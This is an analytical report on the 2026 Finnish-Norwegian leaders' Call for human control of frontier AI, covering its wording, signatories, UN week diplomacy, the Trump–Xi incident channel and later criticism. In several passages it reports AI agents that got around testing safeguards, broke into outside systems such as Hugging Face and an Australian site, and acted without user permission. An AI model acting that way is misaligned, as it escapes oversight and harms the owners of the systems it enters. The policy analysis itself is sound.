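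The stakes were lower with the Call, but the record-keeping problem is similar. A diplomatic note goes into a file, while a text message may stay on somebody's phone. If governments later disagree about what they meant by an "international institution", there may be few records of what Stubb and Støre told them when they signed.

Public scrutiny also came late. On the evening of the launch, NRK's radio programme Dagsnytt 18 asked Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, what an appeal would change. He agreed the question was fair and said governments had little choice but to use every diplomatic and political means they had. A parliamentary debate beforehand might have produced a more specific answer, such as what Norway itself would do next. The lack of one is a small drawback for a non-binding statement, and it would have been hard to hold such a debate in a week.

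Recruiting by personal message may have biased the effort towards governments that already agreed, since leaders with good connections to Oslo or Helsinki were easier to reach. Personal connections cannot explain the whole list, because Kazakhstan and Singapore were on it at launch and Sweden, which borders both Norway and Finland, was not. Støre acknowledged to NTB that progress would depend heavily on China and the United States. NTB does not report whether he or Stubb had asked Xi Jinping or Trump to sign.

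## What the statement of 21 September says and who signed it

The Call is about 240 words long without its signatures. Zeff and colleagues describe it as a two-page paper, and the 22 names take up much of that space. The Call briefly describes the problem and states a principle. It then makes requests of AI companies, of governments and regional organisations, and of UN member states. It sets no deadlines, does not define a frontier AI model, and does not name any company that makes one.

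### The account of the problem

In the English text on the Finnish president's website, the leaders begin with AI's potential to improve lives, advance science and strengthen economies. They then write that the rapid development of frontier models poses serious risks to safety and security "if not appropriately managed". That condition probably made the text easier to sign, because a government can agree with it whether it expects ordinary regulation to be enough or fears a catastrophe.

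The leaders give two reasons for concern. The first is that AI systems have recently got around testing safeguards, exploited vulnerabilities and entered real-world systems without permission. This fairly summarises incidents that AI companies disclosed or confirmed between July and September, so the leaders could safely present it as something "we have seen". They are more careful with the second reason, a warning that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks, which they attribute to "leading scientists and executives". They do not say outright that they agree with the warning, but their demand to "act now" implies that they take it seriously.

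The Call is milder than much of the debate that led to it. It does not mention human extinction, which Anthropic's Evan Hubinger had warned of, or AI that helps to build more capable AI, which Amodei had called the main cause of the recent acceleration. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, responded to the second omission a week later. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026) called for an immediate limit on such "recursive self improvement".

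The Finnish press release goes further than the statement it announces. In it, Finland's president cites the UN secretary-general's view that uncontrolled AI is one of three existential risks facing humanity, along with the climate and inequality crises. The twenty governments might not have agreed on that sentence, but Finland didn't need their agreement to put it in its own press release.

### Human direction, oversight and control

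The statement gives its principle in one sentence: "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control." This covers all AI, whereas the title and the account of the risks concern frontier models. The leaders do not explain "direction", "oversight" or "control". In ordinary usage, people direct a system if they decide what it is for, oversee it if they can see what it is doing, and control it if they can correct or stop it. People failed to direct as well as control the OpenAI agents that attacked targets nobody had given them.

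"Must" is the strongest verb in the Call, but the sentence does not specify who has the duty. "Remain" implies that people have control now, which is slightly at odds with the leaders' description of systems getting around safeguards.

The signatories add that people must develop and use AI in line with international law. States already have that obligation. International law binds mainly states, so it applies to private developers mostly through their home governments. The text does not list forbidden uses or mention weapons.

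### What the leaders ask of companies

The leaders call on companies to develop transparent safety protocols, by which they seem to mean open rules for how a company checks its models. Under these protocols, companies would have to test models for dangerous abilities or behaviour before releasing them. They would also have to give qualified outsiders "sufficient access to assess risks" independently.

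Access is the most practical part of the request. Evaluators are more likely to notice that a model behaves differently during testing if they can study earlier versions, internal test results and monitoring records, instead of only putting questions to the finished product. The leaders do not say how much access is enough or who decides, so a company could meet the wording while showing outsiders fairly little.

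It is also unclear who would make the testing mandatory. The statement places mandatory testing in the protocols that companies are supposed to write, so a company could satisfy the request with an internal rule against releasing untested models. On a stronger reading, testing would be a legal duty, but that would require governments to pass laws, which the leaders never ask them to do. AFP seems to have taken the stronger reading. Its report, published as The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), describes the leaders as urging "binding safety measures", which many of them may well want but did not call for in the statement.

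Tests before release would also have done little to prevent the incidents that worried the leaders, because the models broke into outside systems while companies were testing them. A rule that only requires more testing could create more opportunities for the same failure. Outside evaluators might have noticed a badly isolated test environment. A good safety protocol would also cover how a company runs its tests, but the leaders leave that to the companies.

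The best-known developers had little reason to object to the Call, which asks them for something they had already recommended. By mid-July Hassabis, Altman and Amodei had each published a plan for AI regulation. *AI's biggest rivals converge on AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all three supported independent testing and a US-led body but disagreed about Washington's role. In September Amodei and Altman promised access for outside evaluators. The Call could still help to hold them to their promises and put pressure on developers who have promised nothing.

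That pressure is all the signatories have, because none of the three companies whose chief executives raised the alarm in September has its headquarters in a signatory country. The American government accepted much less on 29 September, when Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, writes that the companies' boards would handle audits themselves, and that no state body would receive reports or be able to punish a breach. Audits by a company's own board are not independent evaluation in any normal sense.

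### What they ask of governments and regional organisations

The statement says governments and regional organisations should "further develop and coordinate common standards", strengthen transparency, and make sure countries everywhere have the means to judge AI models. It names no regional organisation, but the European Commission is the obvious candidate, since its president signed the statement and it can propose binding law for 27 countries.

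Common standards would let one government rely on another's test results. If Singapore and Germany tested for the same dangerous abilities in the same way, neither would have to repeat the other's work, and a company could not pick the country with the easier test. The word "further" suggests the leaders want to continue existing work on standards, though they do not say which work.

On transparency, the leaders ask for "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". In the summer, other governments had to rely largely on what the companies chose to disclose. With shared reporting, a company or its government would alert other countries, and the people who protect a Norwegian hospital or power grid could look for signs of the same attack. But the leaders do not say what makes an incident serious, who has to report it or how quickly. Countries without a frontier developer would mostly receive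 reports, and they would still need American and Chinese companies or authorities to send them.

The strongest verb in the requests is "ensure". The leaders want governments to ensure that countries in all regions have access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation. This would probably cost more than anything else in the Call, which doesn't say who would pay.

The leaders' request is also limited to access to the means of assessing AI, such as trained scientists and test results that a government can trust. Governments' first priority before the Geneva meeting had been help with developing and using AI. The leaders warn against a widening gap in access to AI's benefits, but they do not mention chips, data centres or the models themselves. Kenya, for example, could expect help in deciding whether a model is safe, but no particular help in building or buying one.

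### What they ask of UN members

The leaders ask UN member states, including all 20 launch countries, to build on existing international mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution".

The leaders asked UN members only to explore creating an institution. Members could commission a study, hold a round of talks, decide against the idea, and still have done what the leaders asked. The headline of Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) lost this distinction by saying that leaders "seek UN-backed body", although the picture caption called the institution possible. Zeff and colleagues wrote that Støre and Stubb had suggested creating a global supervisory regime, which also sounds firmer than the statement.

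The text also leaves open whether the institution would be part of the UN. UN members would explore the idea, but they could set the institution up under a separate treaty. That fits Støre's openness to a regional arrangement.

The leaders are more definite about what the institution should be able to do. It would set standards, "enable verification", and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". Verification means checking that states or companies keep their agreements. An institution that only enables it might provide methods, train inspectors or help countries exchange results, while national authorities do the checking. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, wrote that the body would verify compliance, which would be a stronger power.

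A capability threshold is an agreed level of AI ability that triggers a response when a model reaches it. Suppose states had agreed on a threshold for hacking, such as breaking into a well-defended network without human help. Outside evaluators might find that a company's unreleased model could do this. The company or its government would report the finding, and the institution would call states to a meeting. Without the evaluation and reporting that the leaders ask of companies and governments, the institution would not know that a model had crossed the threshold. The text does not say whether the company would have to hold the model back in the meantime, or what the states could decide once they met.

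Under the Call, states meet when AI models cross the thresholds, and no state needs to have done anything wrong. In the Finnish press release, Stubb correctly speaks of calling states together when AI's performance exceeds certain threshold values. But NTB wrongly reported, in a fact box in Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen's article for NRK, that the institution would be able to summon states that cross the limits ("innkalle stater som krysser grensene"). That would resemble a tribunal that an offending government has to appear before, and many leaders would have hesitated to sign a call for one.

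Støre's model was nuclear energy. In Digi.no's launch-day story, he said that nuclear technology can produce power but can also be a dangerous weapon. He said this was why the world got the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose routines and control mechanisms, in his view, make the world safer.

The comparison shows what he would like the institution to become, but it has limits. IAEA inspectors check nuclear material, which they can weigh and seal. An AI model is a set of files that people can copy, and outsiders can only find out what it can do by testing it. The IAEA also had the support of both superpowers. The United States proposed it and the Soviet Union was a member from its founding in 1957, whereas neither of today's two leading AI powers signed the Call.

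### Who signed

Støre's name comes first, followed by Stubb's and Orpo's. The rest are in nearly alphabetical order by country. Twenty-one of the 22 signatories hold national office, and the other is Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission. The 21 represent 20 countries because two of them, Stubb and Orpo, are from Finland.

| Region | Countries | Who signed |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries (4) | Denmark, Finland, Iceland, Norway | Prime ministers, and also Finland's president |
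| Rest of Europe (7) | Estonia, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, Moldova, Netherlands, Spain | Heads of government, but presidents for Latvia and Moldova |
| Türkiye and the Gulf (3) | Bahrain, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | Foreign ministers |
| Central and South-East Asia (2) | Kazakhstan, Singapore | Kazakhstan's president, Singapore's prime minister |
| Africa (2) | Kenya, South Africa | Presidents |
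| North America (1) | Canada | Prime minister |
| Oceania (1) | Australia | Prime minister |

The leaders come from different parts of the world, as the Finnish press release states, but 11 of the 20 countries are European, not counting Türkiye. No country in Latin America, South Asia or East Asia signed at launch.

Eight of the EU's 27 members signed: Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain. Von der Leyen signed as president of the Commission, so her signature does not commit the other 19 governments. Five G20 countries signed: Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye. Of these, only Canada and Germany are also in the G7.

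The signatories also differ in political power. Twelve of the 21 office-holders are heads of government who are not also presidents, and most of them can direct their ministries to follow up. Six are presidents, whose powers vary widely. William Ruto of Kenya and Cyril Ramaphosa of South Africa lead their governments, but prime ministers lead the governments of Latvia and Moldova, and neither prime minister signed.

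The other three are foreign ministers, although the Emirati minister, Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is also deputy prime minister. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a foreign minister can represent a state in concluding a treaty, as its president or prime minister can. Their signatures are therefore not irregular, but they leave the leaders of Bahrain, Türkiye and the Emirates freer to ignore the text later.

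### Who did not sign

Stanciuc names the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as the main absentees. Italy did not sign either, so five of the seven G7 countries were missing. None of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council signed. Sweden was the only Nordic country that did not sign.

A country may be missing from the signatories because its government refused, hesitated or was never invited. The launch coverage gives no reason for most of these countries.

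The American position is the clearest. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), published a week after the Call, reports that the United States does not think global controls are necessary. Støre told the Journal that he heard Trump saying that only beating China mattered. This is his paraphrase, but it agrees with what Trump had said about stricter rules earlier that month. That view would be enough to explain why Trump did not sign, if anyone asked him to.

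China's absence is harder to explain by its policy. The Irish Times reports that China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN framework, which puts it closer than the United States to the Call's requests of UN members. No source explains why China did not sign.

Stanciuc reports that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, said the same week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, but she does not say that this kept him off the list. He was evidently open to working with Norway on AI. In November the two governments agreed to deepen their cooperation on it, including on its international governance, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

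France was working through the G7 and the Security Council, but no source gives this as the reason for its absence. The coverage contains no explanation for the absence of Japan, India or Sweden.

The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) asked whether global rules could be effective without the United States and China. Even if the signatories agree on standards, they cannot make American and Chinese developers follow them.

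### Why reports counted 20, 21 or 22 countries

The launch list names 21 leaders from 20 countries, plus von der Leyen. The Finnish press release includes her in its slightly inexact count of "22 leaders from 20 countries". The Norwegian prime minister's office gave the same 22 names in the same order.

The number 21 appeared on 22 September, when the Dutch government published the statement. Stanciuc, reporting on that publication for The Next Web, wrote of leaders and ministers from 21 countries "together with the European Commission", so her count excludes the Commission. Another country could have joined overnight, because the statement remained open for endorsement, but she mentions no newcomer, and every signatory she names was already on the launch list.

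The Hague Insider's article from the same day suggests how the mistake might have happened. Its headline has 21 countries, but its web address has 22, presumably from an earlier headline. An editor who counted 22 names and then subtracted the Commission, which is not a country, would get 21 if they overlooked that two of the names are Finnish. A miscount is therefore likelier than a new signature, which would not explain why the number was corrected downwards. The mistake may have begun with the Dutch government, since both outlets were covering the Dutch side of the story.

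AFP's figure of "more than 20 countries", from the Monday evening in New York, is also slightly too high. Hindustan Times correctly wrote "over 20 leaders". The differences are small, but any count of later signatures has to start from 20 countries.

### How the two offices presented the Call

Both offices invited more leaders to join and quoted Støre and Stubb, but they described the Call slightly differently. Unlike the Call itself, the Finnish release says that companies should create mechanisms to ensure that AI's development does not threaten humanity's, and it adds auditing to the list of what those mechanisms should include.

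Støre summarized the appeal more briefly for NTB, as two points: companies must take responsibility, and countries need to cooperate on common standards, openness and the reporting of serious incidents. In that summary he left out the international institution, the most ambitious idea in the Call. He brought up the IAEA later in the interview, so he had not dropped the idea, but he evidently did not consider it the main message for a Norwegian audience.

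The two releases differ most in Stubb's comment on the options for dealing with AI. He names competing, cooperating and a third option, which is slowing development down ("bremse utviklingen") in the Norwegian release and withdrawing or pulling back ("vetäytyä") in the Finnish one. He prefers cooperation in both.

The Norwegian and Finnish versions of the comment differ in other ways too. In the Norwegian version, AI is the technology that will matter most in human history, and cooperation is "for me" the best way forward. In the Finnish version, AI is one of humanity's greatest technological changes, and cooperation is the right option. At least one of the offices translated freely, so the change from slowing down to withdrawing may not have been deliberate.

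The difference between the Norwegian and Finnish versions still affects what Stubb seems to think. In the Norwegian version, he chooses cooperation over a slowdown, nine days after Amodei had called on companies to cooperate in order to slow down. In the Finnish version, he says only that he does not want to withdraw, which hardly anyone was proposing, and gives no view on speed. The Finnish version is easier to reconcile with Støre's demand for a pace that people can control, which is the same in both languages. The Call itself mentions the pace of development only in its account of the risks, and none of its requests is for a slowdown.

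## The UN leaders' week and the Trump–Xi meeting, 22 to 29 September 2026

Stubb and Støre published the Call shortly before noon, New York time, on Monday 21 September. Leaders began their speeches at the UN the next day. The Security Council discussed AI on Wednesday, and Donald Trump received China's president, Xi Jinping, at the White House on Thursday. By Tuesday 29 September, Trump had rejected global regulation of AI, agreed with Xi on a channel for AI incidents and announced a voluntary accord with the main American AI companies.

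### The calendar

In recent years, the UN General Assembly has formally opened its session two weeks before the leaders' general debate, which would put the opening of UNGA81 on 8 September. The debate started on Tuesday 22 September. Peltz (2026), in *This year, with shifting political winds, Canada gets more of the spotlight*, wrote that the Assembly's big meeting got into full swing that day. The Call came the day before the debate, when the session was probably about two weeks old.

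| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Probably 8 September | UNGA81 opens |
| Sunday 20 September | Støre meets Carney in Ottawa |
| Monday 21 September | Stubb and Støre publish the Call |
| Tuesday 22 September | The general debate begins and Trump speaks |
| Wednesday 23 September | The Security Council discusses AI |
| Thursday 24 September | Trump receives Xi at the White House |
| Friday 25 September | Xi's state visit ends |
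| Saturday 26 September | The two governments publish what they agreed |
| Tuesday 29 September | Trump has lunch with AI executives at the White House |

Some press accounts confuse this order. The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that the 20 countries issued their statement at the General Assembly on Tuesday. But the statement had been on the Finnish president's website since Monday, and it was never an Assembly document. The Dutch government published it on Tuesday, which may explain the later date.

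### Whether Stubb and Støre chose the date

There is good evidence that Stubb and Støre timed the statement for the UN's high-level week. Støre told NTB on 16 September that he was prepared to discuss AI with colleagues there, and NTB's launch-day story described the phone calls as a drive to gather support before the week began. In the Finnish president's release, Støre said that Norway was working closely with other countries and would also promote the matter during the week. These accounts all date from the launch or earlier, so nobody invented this explanation for the timing afterwards.

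Monday was also practical because Carney planned to be in New York only from 21 to 23 September, according to Prime Minister of Canada's *Prime Minister Carney to attend 81st Session of the United Nations* (2026). A text released on Thursday would have come out after he left. Peltz reports that Canada and about half a dozen other countries also used that Monday to launch a group in support of economic cooperation and international collaboration.

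There is much less evidence about the Trump–Xi meeting. Its date had been public for four months. Trump invited Xi at a banquet in Beijing on 14 May, as The Standard reported in *Trump invites Xi to White House on September 24* (2026). The Washington think tank CSIS noted in *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) that the date coincided with the General Assembly. By 18 September AI was publicly on the agenda, according to the headline of Bull's *Trump will host China's Xi Jingping next week* (2026). Stubb expected to see Trump in New York that week and almost certainly knew about the visit.

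Even if Stubb and Støre knew about the Trump–Xi meeting, they may not have timed the statement to it. No known remark by either leader or an aide gives the meeting as a reason, and neither the Call nor the Finnish release mentions it. Stanciuc, writing on the Tuesday, connected the Call with the next day's Security Council meeting.

Trump himself had scheduled Xi's visit for the UN week, so anything launched for that week would come within a few days of it. The text would also have been an odd message to the two presidents, since it does not name their countries or ask anything of them in particular, although naming the countries might have deterred some signatories. The initiators may well have been glad that the two presidents would be discussing AI three days later, but the evidence supports only the UN week as their reason for choosing the date.

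### Støre in Ottawa

On the Sunday, Støre and Carney held a joint news conference on Parliament Hill, pictured in The Canadian Press' *Carney misses UN event, Lametti steps in* (2026). Støre also told Zeff and colleagues at The Wall Street Journal, speaking from Ottawa, that some leaders step forward and ask "where can we take responsibility, come together?" He contrasted them with the American president, whom he heard saying that "the only thing that matters is beating China in the competition".

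This is the closest either initiator is known to have come to linking the Call with US–China relations. But Støre was talking about the contest in general, and the meeting was still several days away. Other leaders and aides gave the Journal a similar reason for acting. They thought the United States was reluctant to address the risks of a technology that was driving its stock market and economic growth.

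Støre's paraphrase captured Trump's priority but overstated it. Trump set up talks with China on AI incidents that week, which he would have had no reason to do if he cared only about beating it. But he kept returning to the competition. AFP's *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (29 September 2026) reports that he had urged unfettered development to outpace China.

The two Nordic leaders and Carney also had different amounts to lose by annoying Trump. Carney had walked away from trade talks with the United States in August, so signing a text that Washington disliked added little to an existing quarrel. Stubb's influence on Ukraine depended partly on his access to Trump, so the Call's mild wording, which did not mention the United States, suited him.

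### Trump's speech and the other leaders

Trump rejected global efforts to control AI in his address to the General Assembly on the Tuesday, according to Euronews' *Killer robots or super intelligence?* (2026). ABC News' *Top AI leaders to meet with Trump at White House* (2026) quotes him as saying that the United States "rejects" any global attempts to regulate the technology.

Trump is not known to have mentioned the Call, and he had other possible targets, including Guterres and the French plan for the Security Council. His position still effectively answered the request for an international institution, because the UN member with the most advanced AI companies had now ruled out global regulation. In theory the United States could still take part in an institution that only exchanged test results or incident reports, but Trump did not offer that in any of his reported remarks from New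 York.

Trump also promoted "super intelligence" as a new name for AI in general. Researchers normally use that word for a system that would far exceed people at almost everything, and many of the warnings in September were about such systems. If other governments adopted Trump's usage, a rule or capability threshold for superintelligence in the researchers' sense would be harder to write, because the word would also cover an office chatbot.

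AI would have been a big subject in New York even without the Call. Euronews' *Leaders push for stronger AI safeguards at UN* (2026) attributes the attention to incidents in which people had lost control of AI systems and to warnings from company insiders. The same incidents and warnings had prompted Støre, so it is hard to say how much the Call and the speeches influenced each other.

Støre had expected Guterres to make AI an important point in his address. Guterres did raise AI, but the warning Euronews reports was about letting machines make life-and-death decisions. That mainly concerns weapons, which the Call does not mention.

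Norway's foreign minister, Espen Barth Eide, gave the country's speech, according to the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Norway's Statement in the General Debate of the 81st General Assembly* (2026), so Støre did not use the Assembly's podium to promote the Call that week.

Carney missed an event on multilateralism on the Monday because of delays at American airports, and Canada's ambassador to the UN spoke in his place. The title of his office's summary, *Prime Minister Carney advances collective security, climate, and peace priorities* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026), doesn't mention AI. The title is weak evidence of what he discussed in private, but it suggests that the Call was one of many items on his agenda.

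### The Security Council meeting

France held the Security Council's rotating presidency in September and used it to call a high-level meeting on AI and international security for Wednesday 23 September. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can make decisions that bind all UN members, but any of its five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) can veto them. None of the five had signed the Call.

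Four outside speakers briefed the Council. The Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026) gives the planned order, from a French official:

- Yoshua Bengio, from the UN's scientific panel on AI
- Sam Altman of OpenAI
- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, by video
- Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, also by video

Delangue's presence beside Altman gave the meeting a particular edge, since OpenAI's agents had hacked his company in July.

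In *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, 尚 and 谭 (2026) report for the Chinese state news agency Xinhua that the speakers agreed AI's rapid development brought risks and was difficult to regulate. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports the session alongside warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and slip beyond human control. These warnings went further than the Call.

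Bengio also made the stronger request that frontier AI be licensed, saying that AI companies themselves admitted the risks were catastrophic, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*. Licensing lets the authorities refuse a company permission, whereas the Call asks for mandatory tests but gives nobody the power to refuse. Licensing was also the one thing that Trump's June executive order had expressly ruled out. Bengio had avoided policy recommendations when his panel reported in July, so the appeal was a noticeable change, although he may have been speaking only for himself.

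The permanent members disagreed about what should follow. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, who chaired the meeting, said AI's capabilities must not develop faster than people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. He urged states to write rules together within the UN and to build a global mechanism for governing AI. The British foreign secretary, Miliband, said governments must ensure that AI is safe and that companies are transparent, and must get better at preventing accidents. Both positions are close to the Call, so France and Britain probably did not stay off the list of signatories because they disagreed with its main ideas.

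Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, spoke for the United States. He said that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. Stubb and Støre had not called for a pause, though others had.

Russia's deputy ambassador agreed that people must keep control of AI, and put this first. But he wanted each state to choose its own controls, and he said any dialogue must be between governments and rest on consensus. A government can therefore accept the Call's central principle and still oppose any institution for verification. Fu Cong, China's ambassador, called for solidarity and for giving equal weight to development and security. He spoke in general terms and avoided a commitment either way.

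尚 and 谭 report statements but no decision. A binding resolution was never likely, because the American government opposed global regulation and the Russian government wanted national control. Governments heard the executives' warnings in a formal setting, but the meeting did not advance the Call's requests.

### The executives' appeal and the state dinner

Some of the same executives had been seeking a separate agreement between Washington and Beijing. On 23 September the Greek news site LiFO reported in *Οι επικεφαλής της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης ζητούν συμφωνία ΗΠΑ–Κίνας για την ΑΙ* (2026) that leading figures in Silicon Valley were asking for common rules and safeguards before Trump met Xi. Some of the most powerful people in the industry were due to sit at the same table as the two presidents at the White House dinner. LiFO wrote that everybody considered the agreement they wanted almost impossible.

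The appeal was consistent with Amodei's essay, whose last step was coordination with authoritarian governments. It was also practical, because an agreement between the two governments could in principle cover most frontier developers without waiting for a UN institution. Countries like Norway and Kenya would be safer if the agreement worked, but they would have no say in its terms.

Xi's welcome ceremony, formal meeting and state dinner all took place on Thursday 24 September, according to another Xinhua report, *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-US ties* (黄, 2026). The visit ended the next day (The White House, *President Trump, First Lady Conclude Historic China State Visit*, 2026).

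### What Trump and Xi agreed on AI

On the Saturday, both governments issued statements saying they would set up a communication mechanism for AI-related incidents, discuss the risks and benefits of AI, and hold a dialogue devoted to AI in November. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes the Chinese statement as one page long and light on details.

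The rest was mostly about trade. The two presidents extended their trade truce by two months and continued work on lower tariffs for about $30 billion of goods, and China agreed to buy American coal. The AP saw no major breakthroughs, but some analysts thought the AI channel might prove the visit's most important result, according to The News International's *Was AI the real breakthrough at Xi-Trump summit?* (2026). Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, told the AP that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last.

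An incident channel can be useful even between rivals. After the summer's incidents, it is realistic to imagine an American company's AI agents escaping during a test and attacking a Chinese bank. The Chinese authorities might mistake this for a deliberate US government operation and respond in kind. With a working channel, American officials could quickly explain what had happened and share what they knew about stopping the agents. But the statements, as the AP reports them, include no limits on what companies may build and no requirement to test models.

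It is less clear how firm the agreement was. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, an article on a small trade news site, quotes the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, as saying there were "no specific new AI developments". Mills reports that the two sides had agreed only to keep talking and to discuss a mechanism for notifying each other of incidents. The article appeared shortly before the AP's report on the official statements, so Greer may have spoken before the wording was settled. Or he may have thought that a channel with no details did not count as a development. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026), which introduced an expert discussion three days later, describes the dialogue as launched but the competition over technology as unresolved.

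Trump did not change his view on regulation. Mills reports that he intended to "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. The department can prosecute companies after they break the law, but it does not normally test products before release, which is what the Call asks for.

The White House also said that the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

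### Whether Washington or Beijing answered the Call

Neither government is known to have responded to the Call by name. The American position was clear enough from Trump's speech and Kratsios's remarks to the Security Council.

China's position is harder to interpret. Mills reports that Xi publicly called for AI to remain "under human control", which is very close to the Call's central principle. But China had used almost the same phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, three years before the Call, so Xi's remark does not show that he supported it. The similarity does suggest that the principle itself would not have kept China from signing.

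Chinese state media were not hostile to the calls for AI safeguards in New York either. On 24 September, China Daily ran a Xinhua story, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026), whose headline fit the views of many of the Call's signatories. It was easier for China to be sympathetic to these calls while the United States was rejecting them.

The incident channel overlaps with one of the Call's requests, shared reporting of serious safety incidents. There is no sign that the Call inspired it, and AI was on the presidents' agenda before the Call appeared. The Call's signatories wanted governments generally to share reports, but Trump and Xi set up a channel only between their two governments. Nothing in the arrangement would oblige either government to tell Finland if an AI agent broke into a Finnish power company.

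### The White House lunch of 29 September

Five days after receiving Xi, Trump had lunch at the White House with the heads of the American AI industry. The guests included Amodei, Elon Musk, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia sat on Trump's right and Musk on his left, according to a seating chart that Trump posted online (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as he gathers with tech executives*).

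The guests disagreed about the danger. Amodei and Musk had asked for time to let safety measures catch up. Huang and Zuckerberg had played down fears of runaway AI and preferred to leave each company responsible for its own products. The outcome was closer to Huang and Zuckerberg's view. Trump announced that he and the executives had signed a voluntary accord with internal and external reviews of the technology, and praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Earlier that day, at the launch of a government chatbot, he had promised never to "stifle" AI's growth. He also said he would rename AI "super intelligence", according to Stanciuc (2026), in *After AI lunch, Trump backs self-regulation and plans to rename AI*.

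The details of the external review were not available that afternoon, and in Görgen's later account the companies' own boards would handle the audits. That seems less independent than the evaluation the Call had asked for eight days earlier, although the two sound alike. The accord did commit executives who had not joined Amodei's promises, such as Zuckerberg, to some form of review. It also gave the companies a reason to tell foreign governments that they already had an arrangement with Washington.

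NTB's coverage that morning showed how a voluntary system might succeed or fail. Skipperø (2026) reports in *KI-ledere møtes for å prate om sikkerhet* that OpenAI had just postponed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after finding that it acted without clear permission from users and used external tools unsafely. No law required the company to hold the model back. But OpenAI had also apologised to Australia because one of its agents had reportedly gained unauthorised access to a public-sector website there, though no personal data is said to have leaked. Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, had signed the Call the week before, and his government had no part in the accord that Trump and the executives signed.

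## Criticism, later signatures and follow-up, late September to December 2026

A week after the launch, two Norwegian professors criticised the Call for having no real power or legal force. In November, Norway, Finland and three other launch countries signed a more detailed declaration in Paris, together with OpenAI, Anthropic and several other AI companies. The Paris text cites the Call as part of its groundwork but leaves out the Call's idea of an international institution. Mark Carney, the Austrian government and others were promoting that idea separately.

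### Whether Austria and France joined

The President of Finland published a list of 20 countries on 21 September. A Japanese news report of 24 September lists 22, including Austria and France, which would mean that both joined within three days of the launch.

The number alone would be weak evidence, because 22 people had signed at launch and an editor could easily have mistaken people for countries. A miscount is less likely to explain the two names. They are also some reason to reconsider the figure of 21 countries in Dutch coverage on 22 September. If Austria had joined by then and France joined two days later, the count would have gone from 20 to 21 to 22. Stanciuc still listed France as absent on 22 September, which is consistent with that order.

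Other evidence suggests the opposite or is too limited to help. On 28 September the Norwegian broadcaster NRK still counted 22 leaders in *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop* (Eriksen, 2026). An Austrian and a French leader would have brought the total to 24. But NRK may have reused the launch list, and its summary box gives Støre and 22 others, which makes 23.

Frings (2026), in *Kanzler möchte KI-Zentrum der UNO nach Wien holen*, reported in the Vienna newspaper Kronen Zeitung on 28 October that the Austrian chancellor wanted a UN centre for AI in Vienna. The article's tags include "finnisch-norwegischen" (Finnish-Norwegian), which probably refers to the Call but does not show whether Austria had signed it. In November, the Austrian government explained its plans for the centre in APA-OTS's *KIPPPUNKT* (2026) without mentioning the Call in that passage.

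France later signed the Paris Declaration, which praises the Call, but that did not make France a signatory to the Call itself. Government documents therefore still support a total of 20 countries and the European Commission. A total of 22 countries is plausible, and an updated list from Oslo or Helsinki would settle the question.

### What the Norwegian professors said

Morten Goodwin is a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Agder and a member of the Norwegian Board of Technology, which advises the parliament and government. He told Eriksen that the Call in itself has no real power, and that a signature from Støre or any other leader does not steer what an American AI company explores or develops.

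Goodwin also saw the Call as further proof that Europe takes the initiative to regulate rather than to innovate. He said that he too wanted to regulate the big technology companies, and he accepted that such appeals could be useful in the long run. But he complained that the AI race is happening now and that Europe could do much more to build the technology itself.

Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, said the Call contained no legally binding sentences because it was a political appeal. It involves no treaty, no obligation and no possibility of sanctions. "This is a promise to want to make rules. Not the rules themselves," he said. He thought politicians needed to show that they were dealing with the situation, even though they knew they had no power over free American companies.

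NRK made the professors sound more critical of the Call than they were in the interviews. Its headline described them as shaking their heads, but Goodwin saw some possible long-term value in the Call, and Langford agreed only that it seemed a little toothless.

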